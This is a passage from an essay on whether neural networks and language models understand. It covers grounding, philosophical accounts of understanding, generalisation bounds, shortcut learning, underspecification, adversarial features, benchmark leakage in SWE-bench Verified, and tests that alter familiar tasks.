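Bender and Koller's 2020 story about an octopus was written with language models in mind. Two English speakers, each alone on a desert island, send each other messages through an undersea cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands and starts with no English, but it detects statistical patterns very well and learns to predict how one islander will reply to the other. One day it cuts the cable and answers in that islander's place. It handles small talk well, but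 then a bear chases the other islander, who asks how to make a weapon out of sticks. The octopus has never come across a bear or a stick, and it has no useful advice.

Bender and Koller defined meaning as the relation between the forms of language and what people intend to communicate with them. They argued that a system that learns from form alone cannot learn this relation. The octopus story supports two separate claims: that the octopus would fail when the conversation turned to something new, and that its words would lack meaning even if it succeeded.

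The claim that the octopus would fail has turned out to be a poor prediction about language models. The octopus overheard only two people, whereas a language model trains on a large part of what people have written, including a lot about bears. Van Dijk, Kouwenhoven and colleagues (2023) point out in *Large Language Models* that people use language to explain things and to describe objects and processes, so a system that learns from text can recover some knowledge of the world. A simple training task also doesn't imply simple processing. In *Understanding Large Language Models*, Keller and Eisenmann (2026) compare predicting words with natural selection, in which the basic objectives of surviving and reproducing gave rise to complicated ones such as defending a territory and forming social bonds. The comparison shows only that prediction could produce something sophisticated.

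The claim about meaning does not depend on how well the octopus performs. To answer it, anyone who thinks language models mean something by their words must explain how a list of numbers inside a network could be about a bear.

### How training could give a state a meaning

Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) offer such an explanation in *The Vector Grounding Problem*. A vector is a list of numbers, and grounding is whatever connects an internal state or a word to something beyond itself. *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) lists the five kinds of grounding they distinguish: referential, sensorimotor, relational, communicative and epistemic. Referential grounding, by which a state refers to a thing in the world, is the important kind for the octopus. It has two conditions.

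- The state must carry information about the thing. A state that becomes active when a text concerns bears can meet this condition, because the text came from people who had seen bears or had heard about them from others.
- The state must have a history of selection that gives it the function of carrying that information. A heart both pumps and thumps, but its function is to pump, because pumping is the reason hearts have persisted. In the same way, training may have kept and strengthened the bear state because information about bears improved the network's output.

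The condition about function explains how a state can be mistaken. Beckmann and Queloz (2025) explain in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* that a state whose function is to represent one thing is in error when something else activates it. If a state whose function is to represent bears responds to a description of a large dog, it misrepresents the dog. A correlation without such a function, like the one between ice cream sales and sunburn, cannot misrepresent anything.

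Theories of this kind require that a state be present because of what it does, and they usually count learning, as well as evolution, as a form of selection. Training by gradient descent can therefore arguably meet the second condition, even though it produces no offspring and does not select among rival variants as evolution does.

It is harder to say what the training selected for. Text prediction rewards a network for anticipating what people write, so predicting a popular myth about bears can be rewarded as much as predicting a fact. Later training on people's ratings therefore deserves special weight, since raters can reward an answer for being true. Coelho Mollo and Millière think that models with such training are the best candidates for referential grounding. According to *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023), they allow that other models may achieve it in limited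 domains. They also argue that neither a body nor training on images as well as text is necessary or sufficient for it.

Some researchers look for meaning in the relations among a system's own states. Piantadosi (2024) appeals to Church encoding, a technique from logic that represents things by what they do to one another. The number three becomes the operation of doing something three times. A vector could similarly get part of its meaning from how the network uses it with other vectors. Someone who accepted this could answer the octopus argument without relying on the network's training history.

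Coelho Mollo and Millière do not claim that grounded models understand language. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* addresses what grounding achieves if it isn't evidence of understanding. Grounding removes the objection that a model deals only with linguistic forms, since a grounded model can refer to things in the world, such as bears. But reference is a modest achievement. On the same kind of theory, a state in a frog's brain can have the function of indicating flies, even though the frog grasps no reasons for anything.

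### Accounts of understanding

The thought experiments depend on a reader's sense that something is missing, and readers disagree. Philosophers have also tried to define understanding directly, often starting from the difference between knowing why and understanding why. In *Better Understanding, Understanding Better*, Wei (2026) gives the example of a child who is told that faulty wiring caused a house fire. She knows why the house burned, but she does not understand why, because she cannot explain how faulty wiring starts a fire. Like Dennett, Wei treats understanding as a matter of degree, and notes that an explanation good enough for a classroom may not be enough for a university seminar.

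On Alison Hills's account, the child would need to be able to follow an explanation of the fire, give one in her own words, infer from the state of the wires that a fire was likely, and do the same in similar cases, such as an overloaded socket. Generalisation is therefore part of understanding, because these abilities must extend to similar cases. Right answers alone are not enough, since an inspector who always condemned the right sockets on a hunch, and could give no reason, would lack most of these abilities.

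James Woodward emphasises questions about what would have happened if things had been different. Suppose that houses with old wallpaper burn more often because they tend to have old wiring too. A network could use the wallpaper to predict fires and do well on held-back houses from the same town. But stripping the wallpaper would not make a house safer, and after a wave of redecorating the network's predictions would go wrong. Someone who grasps that the old wiring causes the extra fires can foresee this. On Woodward's account, therefore, in-distribution success counts for little, and success after an intervention (a deliberate change to the thing itself) counts for a great deal. EQUATION does fairly well by this standard. If *g* is changed from 9.8 to 1.6, roughly its value on the Moon, its predicted distance for two seconds drops from 19.6 metres to 3.2.

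Philip Kitcher argues that understanding comes from unification, so people understand more as they learn to derive more facts from fewer patterns of reasoning. Newton did this when he brought falling apples, tides and planetary orbits under the same laws. Daniel Wilkenfeld similarly proposes that understanding is compression, which means having a compact representation from which one can recover the information one needs. Being able to use the representation is essential, because a file-compression program can shrink the text of a novel without understanding the plot.

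Compression often loses some accuracy, as when EQUATION neglects air resistance. Philosophers disagree about whether a false simplification can be part of understanding or helps only because of the truths that come with it. They can also agree about what a network contains and still disagree about how well it understands. Freeborn (2026) argues in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* that deep networks often have adequate internal models, which track real regularities and support reliable prediction. By his standard they often understand, but they fall short of the scientific ideal because their understanding is only weakly unifying.

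Other philosophers add requirements that concern neither abilities nor internal structure, such as contact with the thing understood. Chen and colleagues imagine an AI therapist that has learned about a patient called Alex. They also imagine a second Alex, so similar that conversations with her would have left the system in exactly the same state. Some people would still say that the system understands only the Alex it has dealt with. If they are right, a system's history can affect whether it understands, even when that history makes no difference to what the system can do.

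The other requirement is experience. When a mother tells her 13-year-old daughter that she doesn't know what love is, she means that the girl hasn't felt it yet, not that she misunderstands the word. This requirement may explain part of the appeal of the Chinese room, since a Chinese speaker experiences following the conversation and the man with the book doesn't. But there is no accepted way to measure experience in a machine. Chen and colleagues also suggest that experience may be needed only to acquire the right internal model of love, in which case the understanding would consist of the model, not the feeling.

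| Account | What it requires | Is generalisation necessary or sufficient? | What would count for it | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abilities (Hills) | Following and giving explanations and drawing inferences, in similar cases too | Necessary; not sufficient if the system only gives right answers | Correct explanations of new cases that match what the system then does | Right answers with explanations that fail when the case changes slightly |
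| Intervention (Woodward) | Grasping what would change if something else changed | Necessary for changed conditions; success on more of the usual data is not sufficient | Correct predictions about the effects of an unfamiliar change | Predictions that still follow a correlation after the change has broken it |
| Unification or compression (Kitcher, Wilkenfeld) | Deriving many facts from a compact and usable set of patterns | Necessary in practice, since a unifying rule should cover new cases; not sufficient, since many separate rules might cover them too | One compact procedure that handles many kinds of case | A separate stored rule for each kind of case |
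| Contact with the world | The right causal history | Neither | A training history that ties an internal state to the thing itself | A similar state with no such history |
| Experience | Certain feelings or conscious states | Neither | No agreed test | No agreed test |

On the accounts that say understanding requires generalisation, failure on new cases counts against understanding only if it comes from not grasping the subject. The child who misread the question failed for a different reason.

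### When to trust a model

Queloz and Beckmann (2026), in *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding*, argue that anyone who has to decide when to trust a model cannot do without the word "understanding", even though there are many accounts of what it means. They describe three camps. Anthropomorphisers apply words such as "understand" to language models without hesitation. Deflationists think that only mathematical or statistical terms are appropriate. Indifferentists, who seldom defend their position in print, think the question doesn't matter as long as the outputs are good.

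Their main example is a doctor who consults a model about a puzzling patient and receives a surprising diagnosis. A mathematical description of the model will not help her, because it applies equally to a brilliant diagnosis and an absurd one. She could look at the model's record, but two models that score 95% on a test of medical diagnosis may differ in how far they rely on shortcuts. She could restrict the record to similar cases, but which cases are similar depends on the cause of the illness, which she consulted the model to find out.

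So she has to ask about the process that produced the diagnosis. Does the model's answer depend on factors that affect the disease? Would the answer stay the same if irrelevant details changed, and would the same process work on new cases? Is the answer consistent with the model's other answers about the course of the illness and its treatment? Has the model learned an underlying rule? These questions correspond to philosophers' accounts of understanding, including those of Woodward, Hills and Kitcher. According to Queloz and Beckmann, a deflationist who prefers to ask whether the model's pattern-matching tracks the structure of the disease has reintroduced the concept of understanding under another name.

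The argument gives too little attention to cases in which the doctor can check the answer itself. If a blood test can confirm the diagnosis, she can order one and ignore how the model reached its answer. A mathematician can likewise trust a proof once a reliable program has checked every line, whoever or whatever wrote it. The argument is strongest where checking is slow, expensive or impossible and the case is unlike earlier ones, because the indifferentist then has no good way to tell which outputs deserve trust.

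This argument is less decisive against deflationists. A weather simulation tracks how pressure, heat and moisture depend on one another, and forecasters trust it partly for that reason, but few people would say it understands the weather. A deflationist can therefore accept every distinction the doctor needs and still decline to call it understanding. Queloz and Beckmann would answer that the distinctions matter, not the word, and they claim only that some recognisable descendant of the concept must return. That is reasonable, but it does not answer Searle's complaint, because the doctor can ask all her questions without asking whether the model experiences meaning. Understanding is also not sufficient for trust, since a swindler may understand his victim's finances perfectly.

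Van Dijk and colleagues take a more practical view, drawing on Dennett and the philosopher Richard Rorty. People attribute understanding to one another because it helps them predict behaviour without knowing what goes on in the brain, and they could reasonably do the same with a machine if that helped them predict its behaviour. The attribution helps only if the usual predictions come true. If a doctor hears a colleague explain a disease well, she can expect him to be fairly good at recognising it. Queloz and Beckmann warn that she cannot safely expect this of a language model, because it combines many mechanisms, some more reliable than others, and those that produce the explanation may play no part in the diagnosis.

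## What a good test score proves

A good test score proves something about how a model will perform on new cases, even though it does not show whether the model relies on a shortcut. Statistics gives an exact statement of what the score proves under certain conditions, and most of the ways a good score can mislead come from those conditions.

### The statistical guarantee

Suppose engineers test a trained network on *n* cases that played no part in its training. Its true accuracy is the proportion it would get right if they could test it on endless cases from the same source. Hoeffding's inequality, which the statistician Wassily Hoeffding published in 1963, limits how far the measured accuracy is likely to be from the true one. The probability of a gap of ε or more is at most 2e^(−2*n*ε²). Setting this limit to 5% gives ε = √(ln 40 / (2*n*)). For 10,000 cases, ε is 0.0136, so at least 95%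 of such tests give a result within about 1.4 percentage points of the true accuracy. The margin is 4.3 points for 1,000 cases and 13.6 points for 100.

Nothing in the formula describes the network, so the margin is the same for one weight as for billions, and for a look-up table as for a physicist's equation. The guarantee is dependable because it depends on so few assumptions about the system, but for the same reason it gives no information about how the system gets its answers.

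The guarantee a good test score gives assumes that the test cases are independent draws from the same source as future cases. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) calls this a substantial assumption about the uniformity of nature. The guarantee also covers only average performance. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) describes a held-out test as a contract about a model's aggregate performance on future data from the training source. A network could be 95% accurate on such data and still be wrong about every patient with a disease that makes up 5% of cases.

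The network must also be fixed before anyone runs the test. If engineers try 1,000 networks on the same 10,000 cases and keep the best, the margin must hold for all 1,000 at once, so it widens to 2.3 percentage points. Success on the training examples gives no useful guarantee of this kind for the same reason, because training uses those examples to pick one setting of the weights from an enormous number of possible settings. For a network with 1.65 million weights, each stored in 32 bits, and 50,000 training images, the margin that covers every possible setting is about 1,900 percentage points.

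Classical learning theory improves on this crude count by measuring a network's capacity, which is roughly how well it can fit arbitrary labels. If the capacity is low enough for the amount of data, a network that does well on the training examples will probably do well on new cases. This was long the standard explanation of why trained systems generalise, and it implied that a system flexible enough to fit anything would learn noise.

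### Networks that could have memorised everything

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, tested this explanation with CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. They replaced every training label with one chosen at random, so that a picture of a ship might be labelled "frog", and trained standard networks on these images. The labels no longer had anything to do with the pictures, so there was nothing to learn. Even so, a network with 1.65 million weights gave the assigned label for 100% of the training images. It scored 9.78% on the test images, about what guessing among ten classes would give.

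The same network, trained on the true labels, also reached 100% on the training images, but it scored between 85.75% and 89.31% on the test images, depending on whether Zhang and colleagues used two standard techniques for discouraging memorisation. It scored 85.75% with neither, so the techniques helped but were not the main reason for its success. On ImageNet, a much larger collection with 1,000 classes, a network fitted 95.20% of a million random labels. Random labels did not make training much slower.

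A network that can fit random labels has enough capacity to memorise the whole training set. Low capacity therefore cannot explain why it generalises when the labels are true. Gradient descent can also reach more than a small, simple part of what the network could in principle express. Otherwise, as Sterkenburg and colleagues point out, training on random labels should have left many errors, and it left none.

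The network with random labels is about as close as a real network comes to Blockhead, the imaginary machine that looks up all its replies. It has stored its answers and is useless on anything else. A good score on fresh cases shows that a network is doing more than this, and that is a real finding about its competence. The number of weights, the training rule and a perfect training score do not show it, because they were the same in both runs. (The division is not always permanent, since in some small networks memorisation gives way to a rule as training goes on.)

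Zhang and colleagues also trained a plainer network, with 1.74 million weights and every unit in one layer connected to every unit in the next. It fitted the true training labels perfectly but scored only about 53% on the test images. Both networks were big enough to memorise the data, but the plainer one's structure was much less suited to photographs. A network must therefore tend towards some of the many ways of fitting the data, and which ones must depend on its design.

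### Simplicity as an explanation

Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, argues that this preference is for simple solutions and that older theory can account for it. He illustrates this with a polynomial with powers of *x* up to 150, trained with a penalty on each coefficient that grows with the power. If the data lie on a straight line, the perfect fit with the smallest penalty is that line. If the data are noise, the polynomial uses its high powers to pass through every point. It can memorise anything, but does so only when no simpler curve fits. Wilson also reports that a Gaussian process, a statistical method that predates deep learning, reproduces the label experiment on CIFAR-10. It fits partly altered labels without error and still generalises reasonably, though less well as the share of altered labels rises.

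The theory behind his answer asks how briefly someone could describe the trained network, regardless of how many weights it has. With probability at least 1 − δ,

true error ≤ training error + √((*K* ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2*n*),

where *K* is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes the same function as the network. Nobody can calculate *K* exactly, but the size of a compressed file gives an upper limit.

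Suppose a network classifies 50,000 training images perfectly and its function fits into 4,000 bits. With δ at 5%, the formula puts its true error below about 17%. A network that has memorised random labels cannot be compressed like this, because listing one of ten classes for each of 50,000 images takes about 166,000 bits. For that network the formula gives a limit of 107%, which correctly excludes nothing, since the network is wrong on 90% of new images. The inequality therefore distinguishes the two networks, which capacity could not do. It also works in practice, and Wilson cites a calculation that limits the error of a network with millions of weights on CIFAR-10 to 16.6%.

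It is less clear why training arrives at compressible networks. Wilson suggests that, of all the weight settings that fit the data, the simple ones take up far more room, so almost any search will find them first. He cites an experiment in which researchers drew weights at random until they found a setting with low loss. The resulting networks generalised about as well as ones trained by gradient descent. This agrees with the earlier finding that blind mutation can reach the same network as gradient descent.

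Sterkenburg and colleagues, in a draft of August 2026, object that explanations of generalisation now appeal to "simplicity" where they used to rely on a theorem. The classical results concerned the simplicity of a whole class of functions, and they held without any assumption that the world is simple. The newer explanation concerns the simplicity of a single function, and that simplicity depends on the language used to describe the function. The family of curves sin(α*x*), for example, has only one adjustable number but can fit any labels on arbitrarily many suitably placed points. They acknowledge bounds of the kind Wilson uses, but reply that these are tight only when the functions that fit the data happen to have short descriptions in a language chosen beforehand.

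Wilson's inequality is a theorem, and it can certify that a particular network will generalise to cases from the same source, whatever the world is like. But it does not explain why short descriptions should fit photographs of cats and ships. Sterkenburg and colleagues consider whether the world itself is simple, but find that idea too sweeping to explain much. They also suggest that people create some of the simplicity when they collect, sort and label the data.

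If they are right about the data, a network may be picking up a pattern that comes from how the data were collected. The shortest rule that fits a set of photographs need not be about the animals in them. "Mostly green", for example, is much shorter than any description of a cow. So although one of the philosophical accounts describes understanding as compression, a network that has found a short rule is not necessarily closer to comprehension.

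### Two rules with the same score

Imagine 10,000 photographs, half of cows and half of camels. In 95% of them, the cow is on grass or the camel is on sand. In the other 5%, the backgrounds are swapped. One rule identifies the animal by its shape and fails on the 5% of photographs where the animal is half hidden, whatever the background. Another rule uses only the background, labelling grass "cow" and sand "camel". An editor then pastes every animal onto the other kind of background.

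| Photographs | Shape rule | Background rule |
|---|---|---|
| All 10,000, as taken | 9,500 right (95%) | 9,500 right (95%) |
| The 500 with unusual surroundings | About 475 right (95%) | None right (0%) |
| All 10,000, with backgrounds swapped | 9,500 right (95%) | 500 right (5%) |

Hoeffding's inequality guarantees both rules a true accuracy between about 93.6% and 96.4% on unedited photographs. The drop to 5% is consistent with this guarantee because the edited pictures come from a different source. Testing on more ordinary photographs would only confirm that the two rules score equally well on them. To tell the rules apart, a tester has to score the unusual photographs separately or make new ones in which shape and background conflict.

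Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, trained a network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. Stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules fit the data: shape, position, and the number of white pixels (moons are smaller). The network learned position. It did very well on new pictures with the same layout, but its accuracy fell to chance when the shapes moved. Nothing in the data marked shape as the right answer. People expect the rule to be shape, and Geirhos and colleagues concede that the intended rule is "in the eye of the beholder".

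The same thing has happened with real medical data. Geirhos and colleagues describe a network that detected pneumonia in X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for instance from a metal token on the scan. Since pneumonia was more common at some hospitals than at others, the network could predict it reasonably well with little information about lungs. D'Amour and colleagues mention a network for diagnosing skin cancer that relied heavily on surgical ink, because doctors had already drawn around the lesions they judged cancerous. The ink was an excellent clue, but it would be missing if a doctor used the network before assessing the lesion.

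Animals find shortcuts too. Geirhos and colleagues describe rats that seemed to navigate a maze by subtle differences of colour, although rats have poor colour vision. The rats were smelling the paint. They had learned to get through the maze, but the experimenters had wrongly credited them with the ability a person would have used. Anyone who infers from a good score that a network understands pneumonia risks the same mistake.

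### Same training, same score, different rule

In the skin-cancer example, a network that ignored the ink would have scored worse on the usual test, so training favoured the shortcut. D'Amour and colleagues focused more on cases where a better rule would score just as well, but training doesn't reliably find it. They call such a training procedure underspecified, because several rules fit the data with equal loss.

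They illustrate this with a standard epidemic model. Early on, infections grow at a rate of β − 1/*D*, where β is how fast the disease spreads from person to person and *D* is the number of days a person stays infectious. Early case counts determine only this difference, so β = 0.3 with *D* = 10 fits them as well as β = 0.7 with *D* = 2, since both give a growth rate of 0.2 a day. But the model predicts that about 30% of the population will be infected at once at the peak with the first pair, and about 4.5% with the second. A program that fits the early data by gradient descent can arrive at either of these pairs, or another, depending on where it starts.

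To test whether large networks behave similarly, D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on ImageNet. The copies differed only in the random seed, the number that determines the starting weights and other chance events in training. Their scores on the ordinary test were almost identical, averaging 75.9% with a standard deviation of 0.1 points. The researchers then gave them stress tests, each designed to check for a specific weakness. On heavily pixelated versions of the same pictures, the average fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. A copy's score on the ordinary test gave almost no indication of its score on the pixelated one.

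On ObjectNet, a set of photographs of familiar objects in unusual positions and settings, the copies' scores were all close to 26%. Any two copies gave different answers to about half of the pictures, compared with 16% on the ordinary test. Part of that increase is because ObjectNet is harder, and networks that make more errors have more chances to disagree. To check for this, D'Amour and colleagues compared the variation in scores with what they would expect if errors fell at random among the copies, and found that the scores varied more.

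A larger network, first trained on about 300 million other images, did much better, averaging 55.5% on the pixelated pictures. Its copies still differed from one another far more on the stress tests than on the ordinary test. More data and more weights had raised the average score without determining which rule the network learned.

The seed also mattered for medical and language networks. Ten copies of a classifier for diabetic eye disease gave similar results on images from the kinds of camera used in training, but their results diverged on images from a new kind. Copies of BERT, a 2018 language model with 340 million weights, were about equally good at matching human ratings of sentence similarity, but they differed widely in how strongly they associated occupations with men or women. The correlation between those associations and American employment figures ranged from 0.3 to 0.7 across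 the copies.

If copies of a network with the same design, data and training history can follow different rules, then neither the test score nor the training history is enough to identify which rule a copy follows. This also counts against any verdict on neural networks as a class, because one copy could have learned something close to the intended rule while another with the same score had not.

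### Patterns that people cannot see

Networks use some regularities that people cannot see. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to make a network give a wrong answer. A change to a photograph of a dog may be too faint for anyone to notice and still make the network classify it as a cat. Many researchers took such errors for random flaws that arose because networks had fitted meaningless quirks of their training data.

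Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, devised an experiment to test that view:

- They took each training photograph, say of a dog, and picked another class at random, say "cat".
- They altered the photograph slightly so that an ordinary trained network classified it as a cat.
- They labelled the altered picture "cat". To a person, the resulting collection looks like photographs with the wrong labels.
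- They trained a new network on this collection alone and tested it on ordinary, unaltered photographs with correct labels.

The new network classified the ordinary photographs with good accuracy. It could not have learned what a cat looks like from the animals visible in its training pictures, because they had nothing to do with the labels. The faint alterations must have contained patterns that also occur in real photographs of cats. Ilyas and colleagues call these patterns non-robust features. They help predict the right label, but a tiny change to the picture can reverse them.

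A pattern could be both useful and fragile. Suppose that some pattern of light and dark pixels is one unit per pixel stronger in photographs of cats than in other photographs, on a brightness scale from 0 to 255. The difference in a single pixel is little help, but the differences across the 1,024 pixels of a small image add up to a helpful clue. Someone could reverse that clue by shifting each pixel two units against the pattern, without visibly changing the image.

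Ilyas and colleagues also ran the reverse experiment. They built a training set that kept mainly the features used by a network trained to resist such alterations, and an ordinary network trained on that set was much harder to fool. According to Buckner's *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020), removing the fragile features also lowered accuracy on natural images, so those features had been contributing to the network's success.

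This explains only some adversarial examples. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that Preetum Nakkiran had built others from which a new network learns nothing useful. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls these "adversarial bugs" and attributes them to blind spots in one particular set of weights. The old view that adversarial examples are random flaws still looks right for these cases.

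Where the patterns are real, people draw opposite conclusions about understanding. Some conclude that the experiment exposes a failure to understand. A cat is an animal with a certain body and way of life, and a faint pattern of pixels does not help make it one. By James Woodward's standard, a network that grasped what cats are would not change its answer when an alteration to the image leaves the animal unchanged.

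On the other reading, the network has a different kind of knowledge. The patterns it uses predict the right answer on photographs it has never processed, which is what people normally ask of evidence. People don't discount a dog's ability to track someone because it relies on scents they cannot detect. Ilyas and colleagues call the vulnerability a human-centric phenomenon, because training gives ears or a tail no priority over other clues that predict equally well.

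Buckner thinks the choice between these readings has to wait for a theory of artifacts, meaning patterns that come from the way someone produced or processed the data. Lens flare, for example, may help predict that a photograph shows a sunny day, but it comes from the camera. A network that uses the invisible cat pattern has learned something about cats if the pattern comes from fur, but something about websites if it comes from the way they compress pictures of pets. The experiment by Ilyas and colleagues does not distinguish these cases, because the training and test photographs came from the same collection. Buckner also warns against exaggerating how alien the networks are. He reports studies in which people guessed the label a computer would give to adversarial images, and did well above chance for most of the images tested.

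### When test items leak

For all these image networks, researchers could keep the training and test pictures apart. This is much harder with language models, because many tests and much of the training text are on the public internet. Hoeffding's inequality doesn't apply to test items the model has trained on. Suppose a model can solve 60% of new problems but has memorised the answers to 40% of a test. Its expected score is 0.4 × 100% + 0.6 × 60%, or 76%. A larger test with the same share of leaked items would tend to give a score closer to 76%, not to 60%.

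SWE-bench Verified became the best-known example. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* describes it as 500 real bug reports from 12 public software projects, and now labels it "Flawed". A model receives a report and the program's code and has to write a repair, which hidden tests then check. OpenAI, which had created this version of the benchmark, withdrew its support in February 2026. Its *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that the best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, which led the company to ask whether the models or the tasks caused the remaining failures.

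Experienced engineers reviewed 138 tasks that one of OpenAI's earlier models had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and found serious faults in 59.4% of them. Some tests required a specific function name that the task description never mentioned, and others checked for fixes to bugs it didn't describe. A model that understood the problem perfectly could fail such a task, and one that passed had either made a lucky guess or had information from somewhere else.

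OpenAI found that its GPT-5.2 model had solved 31 tasks that its reviewers considered almost impossible. The hidden tests for one task required a setting called "edit_only", which the task did not explicitly ask for. The setting appeared in the model's written reasoning, which correctly linked it to a later version of the software. OpenAI then used another model to question GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview about every task in the benchmark. All three could reproduce the original repair or the exact wording for some tasks. Gemini could reproduce both when given only a task's identification number.

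The audit shows that leaks occurred, but it doesn't estimate how many points they added to any model's score. A model that saw an item in training may also be doing more than reciting the answer. OpenAI compares this to students who get the exam questions in advance, who may not memorise the answers but will certainly do better. Knowing a software project's history is useful to a programmer too, but it is a different ability from repairing an unfamiliar fault, which people took the score to measure.

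Even without leaks, the benchmark's small size would have been a reason for caution. Hoeffding's margin for 500 independent tasks is about 6 points, as large as the six-month rise that OpenAI was trying to explain. The tasks also come from only 12 projects, so they are not fully independent, and the margin for software in general is wider.

OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, on which its check had found fewer and milder leaks. In a later audit, OpenAI estimated that about 30% of that benchmark's tasks were broken too. Secret tests avoid leaks while they stay secret, but outsiders have to trust whoever runs them. Testers can also change a published task so that the memorised answer is wrong.

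## Tests that alter a familiar task

Changing a task so that the memorised answer is wrong prevents a system from relying on leaked answers, and can also show what its answers depend on. Suppose a pupil correctly says that a £20 shirt costs £18 after a 10% discount. Her answer should change to £16 if the discount rises to 20%, but stay the same if the shirt is blue instead of red. A tester can likewise change relevant or irrelevant details of a task and check whether the system responds correctly. On James Woodward's account, understanding requires a grasp of what would happen if things were different, which supports using such tests.

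A pupil who gets an altered question wrong may have memorised the original answer, but she may also have missed the change, found the new sum harder, or run out of time. Most disputes about tests of this kind are over whether the researchers have ruled out these other explanations.

### Adding in base 9

Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, built 11 tasks by changing a rule in something language models did well, while keeping the general method the same. For addition, they changed the number base. Everyday numbers are in base 10, where each place is worth ten times the place to its right. In base 9 each place is worth nine times as much, there is no digit 9, and the number after 28 is 30. The method of adding column by column still works, except that one carries at nine instead of ten. The sum 27 + 62 goes like this:

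- In the right-hand column, 7 + 2 makes nine, which is one nine and no units. Write 0 and carry 1.
- In the left-hand column, 2 + 6 plus the carried 1 makes nine again. Write 0 and carry 1.
- The answer is 100.

In base 9, 27 means 2 × 9 + 7, which is 25 in base 10, and 62 means 6 × 9 + 2, which is 56. Their sum is 81, or 9 × 9, which is written as 100 in base 9. Anyone who ignores the change of base will answer 89.

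Wu and colleagues gave 1,000 such sums in each of five bases to GPT-4, a model OpenAI released in 2023. They also checked that it had followed the change of base by asking which number comes after, for example, 28.

| Base | Answering at once | Reasoning step by step | Step by step, after 16 worked examples | Giving the next number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 82.3% | 60.2% | 99.9% | 98% |
| 9 | 23.4% | 38.6% | 88.4% | 90% |
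| 10 | 100% | 98.2% | 99.9% | 100% |
| 11 | 38.4% | 56.5% | 86.9% | 91% |
| 16 | 63.0% | 74.0% | 88.7% | 100% |

GPT-4 could usually count in base 9, so a failure to understand the instruction explains little of its trouble with adding. The results for base 8 also largely rule out the difficulty of base 9 as the explanation. Wu and colleagues concede that base 9 may be harder than base 10, for instance because its sums have more digits on average. But sums in base 8 have even more digits, and GPT-4 got 82.3% of them right without step-by-step reasoning. Programmers use bases 8 and 16, so both are more common in text than bases 9 and 11. How common a base is should not affect a solver with a general method of addition, but it greatly affected GPT-4. Asking for step-by-step reasoning cut the gap between bases 8 and 9 from 59 points to 22, partly by lowering the score in base 8.

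However, the worked examples raised GPT-4's score in base 9 to 88.4% without changing any of its weights. The model must therefore already have had most of what it needed to add in base 9, even if it seldom used it without examples.

Wu and colleagues also tested GPT-4 on adding longer numbers. When the numbers grew from two digits to four, accuracy fell from 98.2% to 83.4% in base 10 and from 38.6% to 14.6% in base 9. They took the slow decline in base 10 as a sign of memorisation. But there are 81 million pairs of four-digit numbers, far too many for most of the sums to have appeared in the training text, so GPT-4 probably had some procedure for base 10, though it did not transfer well. Wu and colleagues themselves conclude that reasoning and reciting can coexist in one model.

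The size of the drop varied by task. One task used an imaginary version of the programming language Python in which lists start at position 1 instead of 0. GPT-4 correctly predicted the output of 73.5% of programs in real Python but only 24.8% in the imaginary version. When the researchers rewrote the premises of a logic task to contradict common sense, accuracy fell less, from 98.8% to 82.7%.

### Newer models on altered tasks

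Since GPT-4, developers have trained reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer. These models have narrowed some of the gaps without closing them. *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026) compares sixteen models on ordinary probability problems and on problems designed to trigger mistaken intuitions. The models averaged 96% on the ordinary problems and 59% on the counterintuitive ones. ChatGPT 5.4 Thinking scored highest on the counterintuitive problems, with 84%, and models that reasoned before answering generally had a clear advantage. The counterintuitive problems were also more complex, so the gap does not reflect reliance on familiar answers alone.

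Small models can still fail badly when a premise contradicts what they have learned. *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025) reports that accuracy fell from 74.8% to 41.2% for a model with 7 billion weights, and from 64.2% to 36.0% for one with 3 billion. In their written working, the models fell back on remembered facts instead of applying the new premise.

Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, do worse than ordinary models on some altered tasks and better on others. In *Reasoning Can Hurt the Inductive Abilities of Large Language Models* (2025), models had to infer hidden rules in four games, including chess and blackjack. Most scored above 90% on ordinary rules. On one unusual chess rule, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 scored 55–65%, while their reasoning counterparts scored below 25%. The reasoning models may have carried an early mistaken assumption through to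 their answers. But in *Vision Language Models are Biased* (2025), three reasoning models scored above 26% at counting the pieces in altered chess starting positions, while two ordinary models scored below 10%.

*Executable Counterfactuals* (2025) identifies a more specific weakness by separating two types of question about what a program would do. Suppose a program adds a hidden number to whatever the user types, and the question is what it would print for 8. This is easy for someone who knows that the hidden number is 7. It is harder for someone who knows only that the program printed 12 for the input 5, because they must first work out the 7 and then add it to 8. Reasoning models such as o4-mini were almost perfect on coding questions of the easier type but scored less than half as high on the harder type. Some drop is unsurprising, since the harder questions require an extra step. But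 Woodward's standard covers both types, and a doctor who asks whether a patient would have recovered without the drug is asking a question of the harder type.

### A model of people that ignored its instructions

Changing the rules of a task tests whether a system adapts. Researchers can also remove or replace the instructions, which should make a system that relied on them do worse. They have done this with Centaur, a language model built to predict what people do in psychology experiments.

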